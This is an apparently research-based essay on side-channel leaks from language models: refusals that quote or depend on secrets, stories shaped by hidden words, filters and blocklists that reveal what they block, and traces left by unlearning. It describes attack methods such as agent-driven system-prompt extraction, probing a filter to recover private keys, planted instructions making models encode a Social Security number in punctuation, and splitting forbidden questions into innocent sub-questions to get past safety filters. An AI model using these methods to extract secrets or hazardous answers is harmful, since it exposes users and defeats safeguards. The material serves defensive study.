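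Most recent models refuse to reveal confidential information when a user simply asks for it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 500 scenarios in which the model had to keep some information from anyone who didn't supply a password. When a user without the password asked directly, all seven OpenAI and Google models withheld both the password and the information at least 99.8% of the time. The smallest Qwen model revealed the password in 36% of cases. These could include refusals that stated the correct password, but the benchmark only searched for the text, so it doesn't show how many were refusals. Models that reason in writing before they answer often included the confidential information there, so a user who could read the reasoning would learn it.

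Persistent attackers are more successful. In the study by Serpa and colleagues, an AI agent steered by a researcher extracted a 16-character code from the system prompts of 296 out of 363 models. The agent never got the code from another 50, including many of the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But even if a model never states its secret, its refusals or its answers to harmless requests may reveal part of it.

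### Refusals that quote the secret

The simplest leak is a refusal that contains the protected information. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) gave models a certificate of origin, a trade document that records where goods were made, and told them to protect certain details, such as the recipient's name. They wrote 20 tasks designed to extract those details and ran each five times on nine models: four versions of Claude, four of GPT and a small Qwen model.

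Of 895 valid trials, 52 revealed a protected value. In 27 of those, the model refused to share the value but named it in the refusal, as it would by replying that it can't confirm that the goods are going to Hartmann GmbH. These refusals made up only 3% of the trials, and three of the nine models never leaked anything. The split was similar in an earlier run, in which some stray information had reached the models: 24 of the 39 leaks were refusals.

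In these cases the decision to refuse was correct, but the wording revealed the secret. Making the decision independent of the answer wouldn't help, because a model that refused every request could still quote the secret each time. Using the same fixed wording for all refusals would prevent this leak. A filter that searched each reply for the secret would also work if the model quoted it exactly.

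### Refusals that depend on the secret

Serpa and colleagues also found refusals that revealed information without quoting it. They asked three models to repeat a list of random three-character strings. In some trials, they added the first three characters of the secret code to the list, either with the correct capital letter or entirely in lower case. They tried each version 20 times on each model.

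| Model | Refusals with no fragment | With the exact fragment | With the fragment in lower case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

For MiMo and DeepSeek, a refusal was strong evidence that the list contained part of the code. Neither model refused a harmless list in 20 trials, so the true rate of such refusals is probably below 14%. Even at 14%, a refusal from MiMo would almost triple the odds that a fragment was present. DeepSeek's refusals also depended on the capital letter, while the smaller difference for MiMo could be due to chance. Gemini showed no sign of the effect, although 20 trials can't rule out a low rate.

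Every attempt to extract the whole code from MiMo had failed, so its refusals revealed information that its answers had not. Some of its replies revealed even more than a plain refusal would. Two of the four that Serpa and colleagues published repeated the list without the matching item and explained that the item overlapped with confidential information, which immediately identified the fragment.

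The system prompt told the models not to confirm or deny guesses, much like a Glomar response. MiMo and DeepSeek applied this rule mainly when the guess was right, so their refusals effectively confirmed it. Refusing to repeat any list would have been safe, but repeating every list would have been safe too, and less restrictive. Users learn nothing from seeing their own text again if the model would have repeated it whether or not the guess was right.

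It is unclear how much an attacker could recover this way. The trials tested one fragment of one code, and the researchers already knew the code. There are 238,328 possible three-character strings of letters and digits, so searching them in lists of 25 would take more than 9,500 requests, not counting repeats for inconsistent refusals. In 342 conversations with 12 models, attempts based on repeated fragments and differences between refusals never produced the full code.

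### Stories that avoid the secret

A model can also leak a secret when it has no reason to refuse. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to choose which one went with a particular word, so guessing would be right half the time.

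The stories never contained the secret word, but they often showed its influence. In one story, written with the secret word "lighthouse", an old man climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers told the models to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. The table shows how often the reader chose correctly, over about 420 trials in each case.

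| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid everything associated with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

The low scores in the last column can still reveal the secret. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a furious man smashing plates and speeding down a highway, so a reader looking for patience picked the other story. Someone who knew about the instruction could reverse the choice and be right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4. Telling two equally likely words apart takes one bit of information, and GPT-5.4's stories revealed at least 0.02 bits under the ordinary instruction and at least 0.57 under the stricter one. Only DeepSeek's score under the stricter instruction was indistinguishable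 from guessing.

Avoidance did protect the secret from readers with no candidates in mind. Given 20 attempts, the reader named the word for 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction, but only 2 of 210 under the stricter one. Knowing that a story avoids patience is very useful to a reader choosing between two words, but helps little when the reader must consider every word in the language.

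One result from Claude Sonnet 4.6 resembles the missing papers on fission. When told to avoid its secret word, the model set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even when the secret was "copper" or "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. One story without a lighthouse would raise the probability that the secret is "lighthouse" only from 1 in 15 to 1 in 4 or 5, because a few of the other stories had no lighthouse either. But three such stories, all written with the same secret, would raise it to at least 75%, assuming that a model hiding the word always avoids lighthouses.

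Larger models leaked more. In the Llama family, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models showed no detectable leak, but readers matched the word to the right story 84% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the figure rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that instructions affect larger models more over a long text, and that these models can write a wider variety of stories for the secret to influence.

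Short texts leaked much less. When the researchers asked for a short joke, the readers did no better than chance, scoring between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke didn't reveal which of those 11 it had. The joke may still have revealed that Opus had a secret, because Opus always told a different joke when it had none, but other differences between the two prompts could explain the change. Jokes of several paragraphs did leak for some models, with scores of 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays, which leave less room for invention, leaked clearly only for Llama.

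A decoy can make a model leak less about the real secret. Holtzman and West gave each model a second word and told it to concentrate on that one instead. For Llama, readers then identified the real secret only 51% of the time but the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy partially protected DeepSeek and Opus, lowering their scores for the real secret by 16 to 19 percentage points, and had little effect on Sonnet.

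In the experiment, each secret always had the same decoy, such as "bracket" for "umbrella". An attacker who knew the pairs could have worked out the secret from the decoy, so a real system would need to choose decoys at random.

These experiments used single words and creative writing, with only models as readers, so they don't show how much a business letter would reveal about a real confidential record.

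### The number that never comes up

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested secrets closer to a PIN. They gave eight models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then made ordinary requests, such as for a list of random numbers, and tried to work out the secret from the replies.

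Suppose a model never outputs its two-digit secret but picks each of the other 99 numbers with equal probability. After 250 outputs, about eight other numbers would also be missing by chance. After 1,000, the secret would almost certainly be the only one missing. Real models choose unevenly even without a secret, so the researchers first had to learn each model's usual pattern of choices. They gave the model many secrets they had chosen themselves and trained a second, smaller model, called a decoder, to guess the secret from the replies.

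With the best combination of request and decoder, researchers recovered every two-digit secret they tested on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did not leak secrets of four digits or more. Training a decoder for Opus cost about $54 in model use for two digits and $5,000 for four. An attacker would pay this only once, because the same decoder could work against other users of that model.

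The secret affected more than the choice of numbers. In another test, the researchers sent real users' requests to models holding a single-digit secret, then deleted every digit from the replies. They still recovered Opus's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the length of the replies was the best clue to the secret.

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leak to suppression, where a model produces the protected number less often than chance. Their best evidence comes from placing several numbers in the context and telling the model to protect only one. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance from most models, but not from the others. Models that suppressed more also tended to leak more. That pattern came mainly from the gap between models that leaked and models that didn't, so it doesn't explain the differences among the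 models that leaked. For example, GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Opus did but leaked less.

Stronger instructions often made the secret easier to recover. The decoder identified 64% of the digits in Opus's two-digit secrets when Opus was given a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5% when it was given one short sentence asking it to keep the secret private. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the decoder's accuracy fell from 62% to 17% with the shorter instruction, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro it stayed between 66% and 71% regardless of wording. These results are less certain than the main ones because they come from only ten secrets and the decoder was trained on a different instruction, but they give developers a reason to doubt that a sterner warning makes a secret safer.

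Realistic conditions weakened the attack for most models. When the secret was one line in a personal file, surrounded by other numbers, the recovery rate for two-digit secrets fell from 38% to 3% for Opus. It did not fall for Gemini, where it was 60%.

Fairoze and colleagues also tried to detect which facts about a user were in Opus's context when it wrote routine messages. One email about productivity at work never mentioned that the user had read two books on adoption, but the classifier detected that this was in the context. However, it flagged only 64% of the facts that were present and also flagged 32% of those that were absent, so a positive result only doubled the odds that a fact was present. A judge that looked for explicit mentions did worse overall, although it raised far fewer false alarms. The test covered one invented user, so it shows that ordinary writing can reveal personal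 facts but doesn't show how often this happens.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

A defence against one of these leaks may do nothing about the others.

| How the secret leaks | Searching replies for the secret | One fixed wording for refusals | Keeping the secret out of the context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refusal quotes it | Works for exact quotes | Works | Works |
| The model refuses only when the secret is involved | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Works |
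| Other replies avoid it | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Works |

Searching replies for a secret can also create a new leak. If a program blocks every reply that contains the secret, a user can test a guess by asking the model to repeat it and seeing whether the program blocks the reply.

A search also misses secrets in coded form. Fairoze and colleagues planted instructions that made two AI assistants, Opus and Gemini, signal a nine-digit Social Security number through their punctuation. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini, though neither assistant ever disclosed it when asked directly. Opus also wrote the number openly in 69 of its 70 trials, which a search would have caught, but Gemini never wrote it openly.

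Keeping the secret out of the context works against all three leaks for the same reason. If the model's context is identical whether the code is 1234 or 9876, every refusal, story and list of numbers is as likely with one code as with the other. The model is in the same position as the keeper who decides without looking in the files. (This doesn't cover a secret that the model learned in training, which is stored in the model itself.)

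When a record is protected by a password, an ordinary program can check the password and give the model the record only if the password is correct. The model then cannot leak the record to someone who guesses wrong, although the program must not give clues through its response time.

Lee and Lee tested a similar arrangement. Their program removed the protected fields from each certificate before the model saw it. Without the program, the protected values reached the models in all 439 trials, and 61 replies revealed them. Most of those replies came from the small Qwen model. With the program, no protected value reached a model and no reply revealed one. The models completed 219 of 220 harmless tasks with or without the program.

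The program removed the same fields from every certificate. If it had removed the recipient's name only for companies under investigation, a blank would have revealed that the recipient was under investigation, just as a selective refusal would.

Removing named fields doesn't help when the same information appears elsewhere. In seven test cases, a protected value appeared somewhere the program didn't cover, such as a free-text comment, and reached the model every time. Lee and Lee also point out that the permitted details may be enough to identify a small exporter.

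Sometimes the model needs the secret to do its job. A program can add an account number to a letter after the model has written it, but the model can't summarise a health record without reading it. In that case, the developer can give the model the record for that task only and start every other task with a fresh context.

If the secret can't be removed, the model's other replies would need to be the same whatever the secret was. For a short code, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training the model to produce the protected number as often as any other number. They don't know how to do this for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the alternatives the model would have to treat alike.

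## What do filters and unlearning reveal about what they remove?

Keeping a secret out of the context doesn't protect it if the model learned it in training. Language models can memorise passages of their training data, including private or copyrighted text, and repeat them. A developer can add a filter that blocks those passages, or train the model further to remove them. Either method can show outsiders what the model had memorised.

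### A filter that confirms what it blocks

During an internal trial of its programming assistant, Copilot, GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 Python suggestions for code quoted from the training data. GitHub later added a setting that blocks suggestions matching that data.

A strict filter of this kind checks each token (a word or part of a word) before the system outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of, say, 20 tokens that appears in the training data, the filter substitutes the model's next most likely token. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that outsiders can therefore be certain that any 20-token sequence the system outputs wasn't in the training data.

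Testing for presence is harder because, even without a filter, a model may not produce a passage if it assigns other words a higher probability. If users can switch the filter off, an attacker can find an opening that the unfiltered model continues correctly, then try the same opening with the filter on. If the continuation changes, the passage was in the data. If the filter is permanent, the attacker can paste the whole passage into the prompt several times and stop just before the end of the last copy. A capable model will almost always complete the pattern, so a failure suggests that the filter blocked it.

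Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on Copilot with code from tqdm, an open-source library whose history records the date of each change. Results for older changes were mixed, but with the filter on, Copilot could still produce the code from every change after October 2021. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around that month, which matched the date for other OpenAI models of the period. They didn't know exactly how the filter worked. It seemed to block near matches too, so one blocked piece of code was weaker evidence than the pattern across many.

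In their other experiment, a simulation, they built a filter from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and added 1,000 private keys, the long random strings that computers use to prove their identity. The keys were only in the filter, so the models had never seen them. The attacker began with the standard header of a key file, tested possible next tokens, and kept those that the filter seemed to block. A wrong choice soon led to a dead end, and the attacker went back. This recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. The success rate was almost the same for models of 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as one would expect if the leak came from the filter.

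Without a filter, attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data usually have limited success. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) attributes this to the huge, varied datasets that developers use and the few times a model trains on each text. Training the model with differential privacy wouldn't stop the leak through a filter, because the filter checks the original data directly. But the leak depends on a filter that covers the whole training set, and in 2023 Debenedetti and colleagues knew of only one in wide use, Copilot's.

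Filters can also reveal what other users have submitted. Some image classifiers keep a record of everyone's submissions and reject near copies, because attackers often submit many slight variations of one image. An outsider can therefore submit a picture and learn from a rejection that somebody has already sent it. In a test with 1,000 submitted images and 1,000 new ones, this method classified every image correctly. A database auditor that keeps one history for all its users has a similar problem.

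### Two blocklists that outsiders uncovered

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* describes an error message that appeared even when users spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. People soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

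Outsiders correctly inferred that a separate filter was responsible. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which lets developers use the models without the ChatGPT app. He also noted that many of the six people named had complained that ChatGPT defamed them.

The evidence was strongest for Hood, an Australian mayor. He threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was a whistleblower. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, a reader noticed the block on his name in 2023, about a month after the threat. TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false claims.

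People mostly guessed at why "David Mayer" was blocked. Some thought the name referred to a member of the Rothschild family, a late historian, or, as Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports, a Chechen militant who had used it as an alias. *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* discusses another theory, that all six people whose names were blocked had asked OpenAI to erase their data under European privacy law. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, but the other five names stayed blocked. The error showed that the name was on a list, but not which David Mayer it referred to or whether anyone had asked for the block.

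The block drew attention to people who may have wanted less of it, and it inconvenienced others with the same names. A report in the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher who can't get help sorting a class list because one pupil is called David Mayer. It adds that a website could include a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from reading the page. A less conspicuous filter could have given the reply ChatGPT gives when it has no information about someone. That might have hidden a private person among millions of others, but it would have looked odd for Turley, a well-known television commentator.

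GitHub tried to hide Copilot's list of blocked words by shipping it as 1,170 hashes, which are codes computed from words by a function that is hard to reverse. But anyone can run the function on every word in a dictionary and look for matches, so hashing gives little protection to ordinary words. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, worked on the list with colleagues, and TechRecipe reports that they decoded all but two entries. An outsider could then check a decoded word by using it in a program and seeing whether Copilot stopped making suggestions.

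The list included slurs, but also "man", "woman", "liberal" and "socialist". NYU's *Banned* quotes Dolan-Gavitt's view that the list was unsophisticated and his informed guess about the motive, that nobody wants to be "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry". A better clue to the motive was an entry naming a function from the video game *Quake III Arena*. The name isn't offensive, but Copilot had caused a copyright row by reproducing the function's code.

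Copilot's list of banned words treated some everyday subjects as controversial, but it doesn't show that GitHub took a political side, since it blocked both "Israel" and "Palestine". Some users did infer a political bias. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, an archived GitHub discussion, someone who worked in fashion called the banned words an American bias, because age and gender were ordinary categories in their software.

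### Mapping what a model won't discuss

A model trained to refuse may have no blocklist to decode. Researchers can still find its forbidden topics by asking about many subjects and recording the refusals, but they need to know what to ask. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, got the models to suggest topics. They wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and let the model continue. They then used each new topic to start another list.

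A model might invent such a list, so the researchers tested each suggested topic separately. They had the model write six requests about the topic and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. They first tried the method on Tulu 3, a small model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. The method found 83% of those topics, while simply asking the model for its forbidden topics found 77%.

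The advantage was much greater with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Direct questions didn't reveal its political restrictions, but the new method found refusals about Tibet, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system. DeepSeek had made this version by training Meta's Llama further, and the Llama model that the researchers tested didn't refuse to discuss these subjects. This suggests that the further training introduced the restrictions, although it doesn't show whether DeepSeek intended all of them.

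The same method exposed a mistake at Perplexity, an American company that had retrained this model to remove the censorship. A compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, still refused ten groups of political topics that the uncompressed version did not refuse. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed version for censorship but served customers the compressed one. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

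Some signs of censorship are easier to interpret than others. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 sensitive topics and found that DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests a filter. A subtler sign is the absence of any written reasoning before a reply, which Rager and colleagues found in 96% of refusals. But their figures imply that it also occurred in about 64% of the other replies they sampled, so missing reasoning raised the odds of a refusal by only half.

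A refusal may also reflect ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) warns that some replies counted as refusals said the model didn't know the politician it was asked about. This matters for Chinese models because decades of internet censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text available for training.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), tried to separate these explanations. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, switching to English should have made a large difference, but it made a much smaller one than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models also refused 30 less sensitive questions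 far less often, so a general lack of ability couldn't explain the gap either. Pan and Xu suspect that government rules are an important cause, but caution that an observational study can't prove it.

Comparisons between models can mislead if researchers choose the questions by looking at one model's refusals. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1 and found that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, censored only about 13% of them. V3 may well be less restricted, but almost any other model would have looked more open than R1 on prompts selected this way.

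In all these cases, the leak helps the public. Companies rarely publish their refusal policies, and a government that orders censorship has little reason to list what it censors. A model with uninformative refusals would also be harder to scrutinise. False answers can hide censorship better than refusals do, because a count of refusals misses them. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

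It would also miss differences in opinion. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found no significant difference in how often models refused to give opinions on permissive and repressive governments. But the models were more likely to support permissive governments, and also to say that people should not protest against repressive ones.

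### Does unlearning leave a trace?

Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove chosen knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. The training balances making the model worse on that material against preserving its performance on everything else. If it worked perfectly, nobody could tell the resulting model from one that had never seen the material.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, showed that current methods fall short of this. They trained a small classifier to tell apart replies from models before and after unlearning hazardous knowledge. It easily recognised replies about the removed subject, since an unlearned model often becomes incoherent there. It could also often recognise an unlearned model from its answers to ordinary exam questions. One unlearning method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on the hazardous text. The table gives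 the classifier's accuracy on exam answers from RMU models, as listed in Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy from the text of ordinary answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 77% |
| Yi | 34 billion | 96% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The table supports this only loosely, because it covers four models from different families. Its figures are for single answers, but an attacker can ask more than one question. If the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 11 answers from the Llama model would be right more than 98% of the time.

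How easily unlearning can be detected also depends on the method. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the research, reports that a classifier given only text was 99–100% accurate on Zephyr for NPO, a cruder method that pushes the model away from its original answers and damages its writing in general. With access to the activations, the classifier generally exceeded 90% for RMU as well. But it had to be trained on examples from models before and after unlearning, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system, and a classifier trained on Llama did poorly on other models.

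It is easier to tell that a model has forgotten something than to work out what it forgot. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) made each of several Llama 2 models unlearn the answer to a question, then tried to identify the question. *FUMA*, an earlier version of the paper by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, gives the results for choosing among five candidate questions, where a random guess would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4 picked the right question 22.5% of the time using only the models' written answers. An attacker with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, was right 99% of the time.

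The attack's 99% success rate partly reflects how the researchers did the unlearning. They put the changes in a small set of added layers, and the attack measured how strongly each question would affect those layers compared with the rest of the model. A simpler attack without this comparison succeeded only 35–41% of the time. Unlearning might therefore be harder to detect if a developer blended the changes into the main weights, though the experiment didn't test that.

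The trace matters because unlearning may only suppress knowledge. Other researchers have recovered supposedly deleted material with clever prompts or a little retraining, so an attacker can use signs of unlearning to choose which models to target. A model's owner can also use the trace. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a model unlearn a few chosen answers so that their unusually low probabilities can later identify a stolen copy.

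Regulators might also want to look for traces, to check that a company has really deleted someone's data. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, proved that an inspector who relies only on questioning the model can't reliably detect incomplete deletion without learning something about the people whose data remain. Suppose a hospital says it has removed a patient from a model that predicts disease, but has made only half of the necessary change. The questions that best expose the cheating are about patients like the one removed, and the answers also help show whether a similar patient is still in the data. The proof covers convex models, a simple class whose training has a single best solution. Language models aren't in that class, but Tang and colleagues found the same tension in experiments on some more complex models.

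### Can a model's ignorance give it away?

A developer can avoid unlearning by removing the material before training. The model then has no suppressed knowledge to recover. Chen and colleagues' classifier would also have no earlier version of the model to learn from and no later adjustment to detect.

Removing data after a model's release is less safe than removing it before, because outsiders may be able to query both the old model and the new one. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that can use the difference between the two models to extract the removed data. The attack applies even when the developer retrains from scratch without the data, which is widely considered the best form of unlearning.

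Filtering training data can also leak information if the decision to remove one item depends on another. Debenedetti and colleagues studied filters that delete duplicates. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph is in a training set, and manages to add a copy with the wrong label. If the filter deletes every copy of a duplicated image, the mislabeled copy survives only if the original wasn't there, so the attacker can find out by testing whether the model has learned the wrong label. A rule that removes every document about a given poison doesn't have this weakness, because the decision to remove one document doesn't depend on the others.

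A model that knows a lot about chemistry but nothing about one well-documented poison would look suspicious, as physics journals did when papers on fission disappeared. The gap is stronger evidence of filtering when a similar unfiltered model would be likely to know the topic. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer filtered out a topic, and that a filtered model would fail a test on it 90% of the time. If unfiltered models fail only 5% of the time because the topic is widely discussed, a failure raises the probability of filtering to 67%. If they fail 60% of the time because the topic is obscure, a failure raises it only to 14%.

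This kind of leak is plausible, but the experiments on unlearning don't measure it. Developers could make a gap less conspicuous by also removing some harmless related material, though this would make the model less knowledgeable. An outsider who found the gap would learn only that the developer probably considered the topic dangerous, which a published list of hazards would also show. They would still have to get the missing information elsewhere.

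## Can refusals show which dangerous answer is the right one?

A gap in a model's knowledge can show an outsider that a topic is probably dangerous. A refusal might reveal more to someone who already has a list of possible answers. Suppose an attacker has found four methods, A, B, C and D, for doing something harmful, but only one works and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker asks a language model about each method in the same words. The model explains why A, B and D would fail but refuses to discuss C, so the attacker concludes that C works.

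This would matter most if the four methods came from an unreliable source, such as a weaker model that answers every question but often makes mistakes. The attacker could then use the better model's refusals to check the weaker model's answers.

### How much does one refusal reveal?

Language models are less consistent than the keeper of the eight files, so the attacker has to work with probabilities. Suppose the four candidates are equally likely to work, and the model refuses to discuss the working one 90% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If the attacker asks about C, the chance that C works and the model refuses is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the chance that C doesn't work and the model refuses is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. A refusal therefore raises the probability that C works from 25% to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.15), or 60%.

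If the model refuses to discuss the other candidates 80% of the time, the same refusal raises the probability only to about 27%. The table compares the two models, assuming each decides about every candidate separately.

| | Refuses wrong candidates 20% of the time | Refuses wrong candidates 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that C works after a refusal on C | 60% | 27% |
| Chance that C works after an answer on C | 4% | 14% |
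| Chance that C works if C is the only one of the four refused | 92% | 43% |
| Chance of picking the right candidate after asking about all four | 68% | 28% |

Over-refusal makes it harder to tell which dangerous answer is right, much as extra denials hide information in a database. Cutting needless refusals from 80% to 20% therefore makes each remaining refusal more informative, as with the narrower biology filter on Fable 5. Even the model that over-refuses reveals some information when C is the only candidate it refuses, although this would happen less than 2% of the time.

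### Warnings, partial answers and interrupted replies

The same calculation applies to any visible reaction that is more common for the working method. Suppose a model answers questions about all four methods, but adds a safety warning 70% of the time for the one that works and 10% of the time for each of the others. A warning on C raises the probability that C works from 25% to 70%, and the attacker also gets an answer.

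*Code Red!* (2025), which tests models on harmful programming requests, counts an answer with a warning as unsafe. It notes the argument that a warning shows the model recognized a risk and encourages responsible use, but says users may ignore it. A malicious user may also want the warning because it shows which answer is dangerous. Removing warnings would be a poor solution, because an honest person choosing between four methods needs to know which one is dangerous. Putting the same general warning on all four would keep a malicious user from learning this, but it would also tell the honest user less.

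Some refusals contain part of the answer. *BioDisclose* (2026) counts a reply as a pure refusal only if it contains no substantive technical evidence, and scores any other reply by what it discloses. The grading rules in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) treat categories, constraints and indicators as useful information, even when they accompany a refusal. For example, a model might decline to explain C but mention that it requires specialist training, which suggests C could work.

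Models also differ in how much they explain their refusals. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Claude models tended to include some explanation, while OpenAI's models often answered questions about chemical risks with a short sentence such as "I can't help with that". An explanation helps an honest user rephrase the question, but unlike a fixed sentence, it can vary from one candidate answer to the next.

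An output filter that checks a reply while the user is reading can cut the reply off midway. If the reply discusses the four candidates in order and stops soon after it reaches C, the user can see roughly where the filter reacted. One interruption is weak evidence, because the filter may have reacted to the reply as a whole. The developer can prevent this leak by holding back every reply until the check is complete, but this makes all users wait.

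### Measuring what the attacker learns

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, proposed a score for how much a model helps someone towards a forbidden answer, which they call impermissible information leakage. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gives the correct answer before questioning the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

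With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. In the four-candidate example, a refusal on the working candidate leaks 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.25), or 0.76 bits, if the model refuses the others 20% of the time. If it refuses them 80% of the time, the refusal leaks only 0.03 bits.

Multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up confident. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores about 2.85 bits and the second 0.03. The score is negative if the attacker becomes less confident in the correct answer, such as when the model refuses a wrong candidate. If the attacker asks one question about a randomly chosen candidate, the average leakage over all possible outcomes is about 0.22 bits in the first case and less than 0.01 in the second.

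Glukhov and colleagues used this score to test whether harmless answers could be combined into a dangerous one. A small model, acting as the attacker, broke each forbidden question into sub-questions that looked innocent and asked a larger model up to three of them in each of two rounds. It extracted the useful parts of the replies, then answered the original question. The researchers compared the small model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the questioning.

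They used 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a published multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They chose questions that a safety filter would block if someone asked them directly, and left out any for which the attacking model's confidence in its answer was already about 97%. Filters checked both the questions and the replies. For comparison, they also ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt to get past a model's defences.

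The innocent sub-questions leaked more information on average than PAIR and triggered the filters less often. They also worked against a target model that had undergone unlearning. The method often failed when a sub-question left out necessary context or repeated the original question. An earlier version of the paper (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gave average leakage scores for a smaller set of questions and a single filter model.

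| Attacking model | Subject | Innocent sub-questions | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The difference for Mistral on chemistry could be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant.

These experiments did not measure how much refusals reveal. When a filter blocked a query, the attacking model received no response, and it recorded only non-empty replies. A blocked question about C therefore added nothing to its record, even if C was the only candidate the filter blocked. The record could include refusals written by the target model itself, but the researchers didn't measure their effect separately. An attacker who also learned from the blocks might have done better.

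The paper's theory covers blocked replies, since it defines a safe system as one that keeps the average leakage across everything it might return below a chosen limit. The 2024 version proposes meeting the limit by randomly replacing some replies with blank ones. Suppose a system blanked nine out of ten replies, whatever the answer was. A blank would reveal nothing, and a reply that settled the choice between four candidates would leak 2 bits, so the average would be 0.2 bits per question. But an attacker who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting the answer, and honest users would lose nine out of ten replies.

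### Has anyone measured the signal in real refusals?

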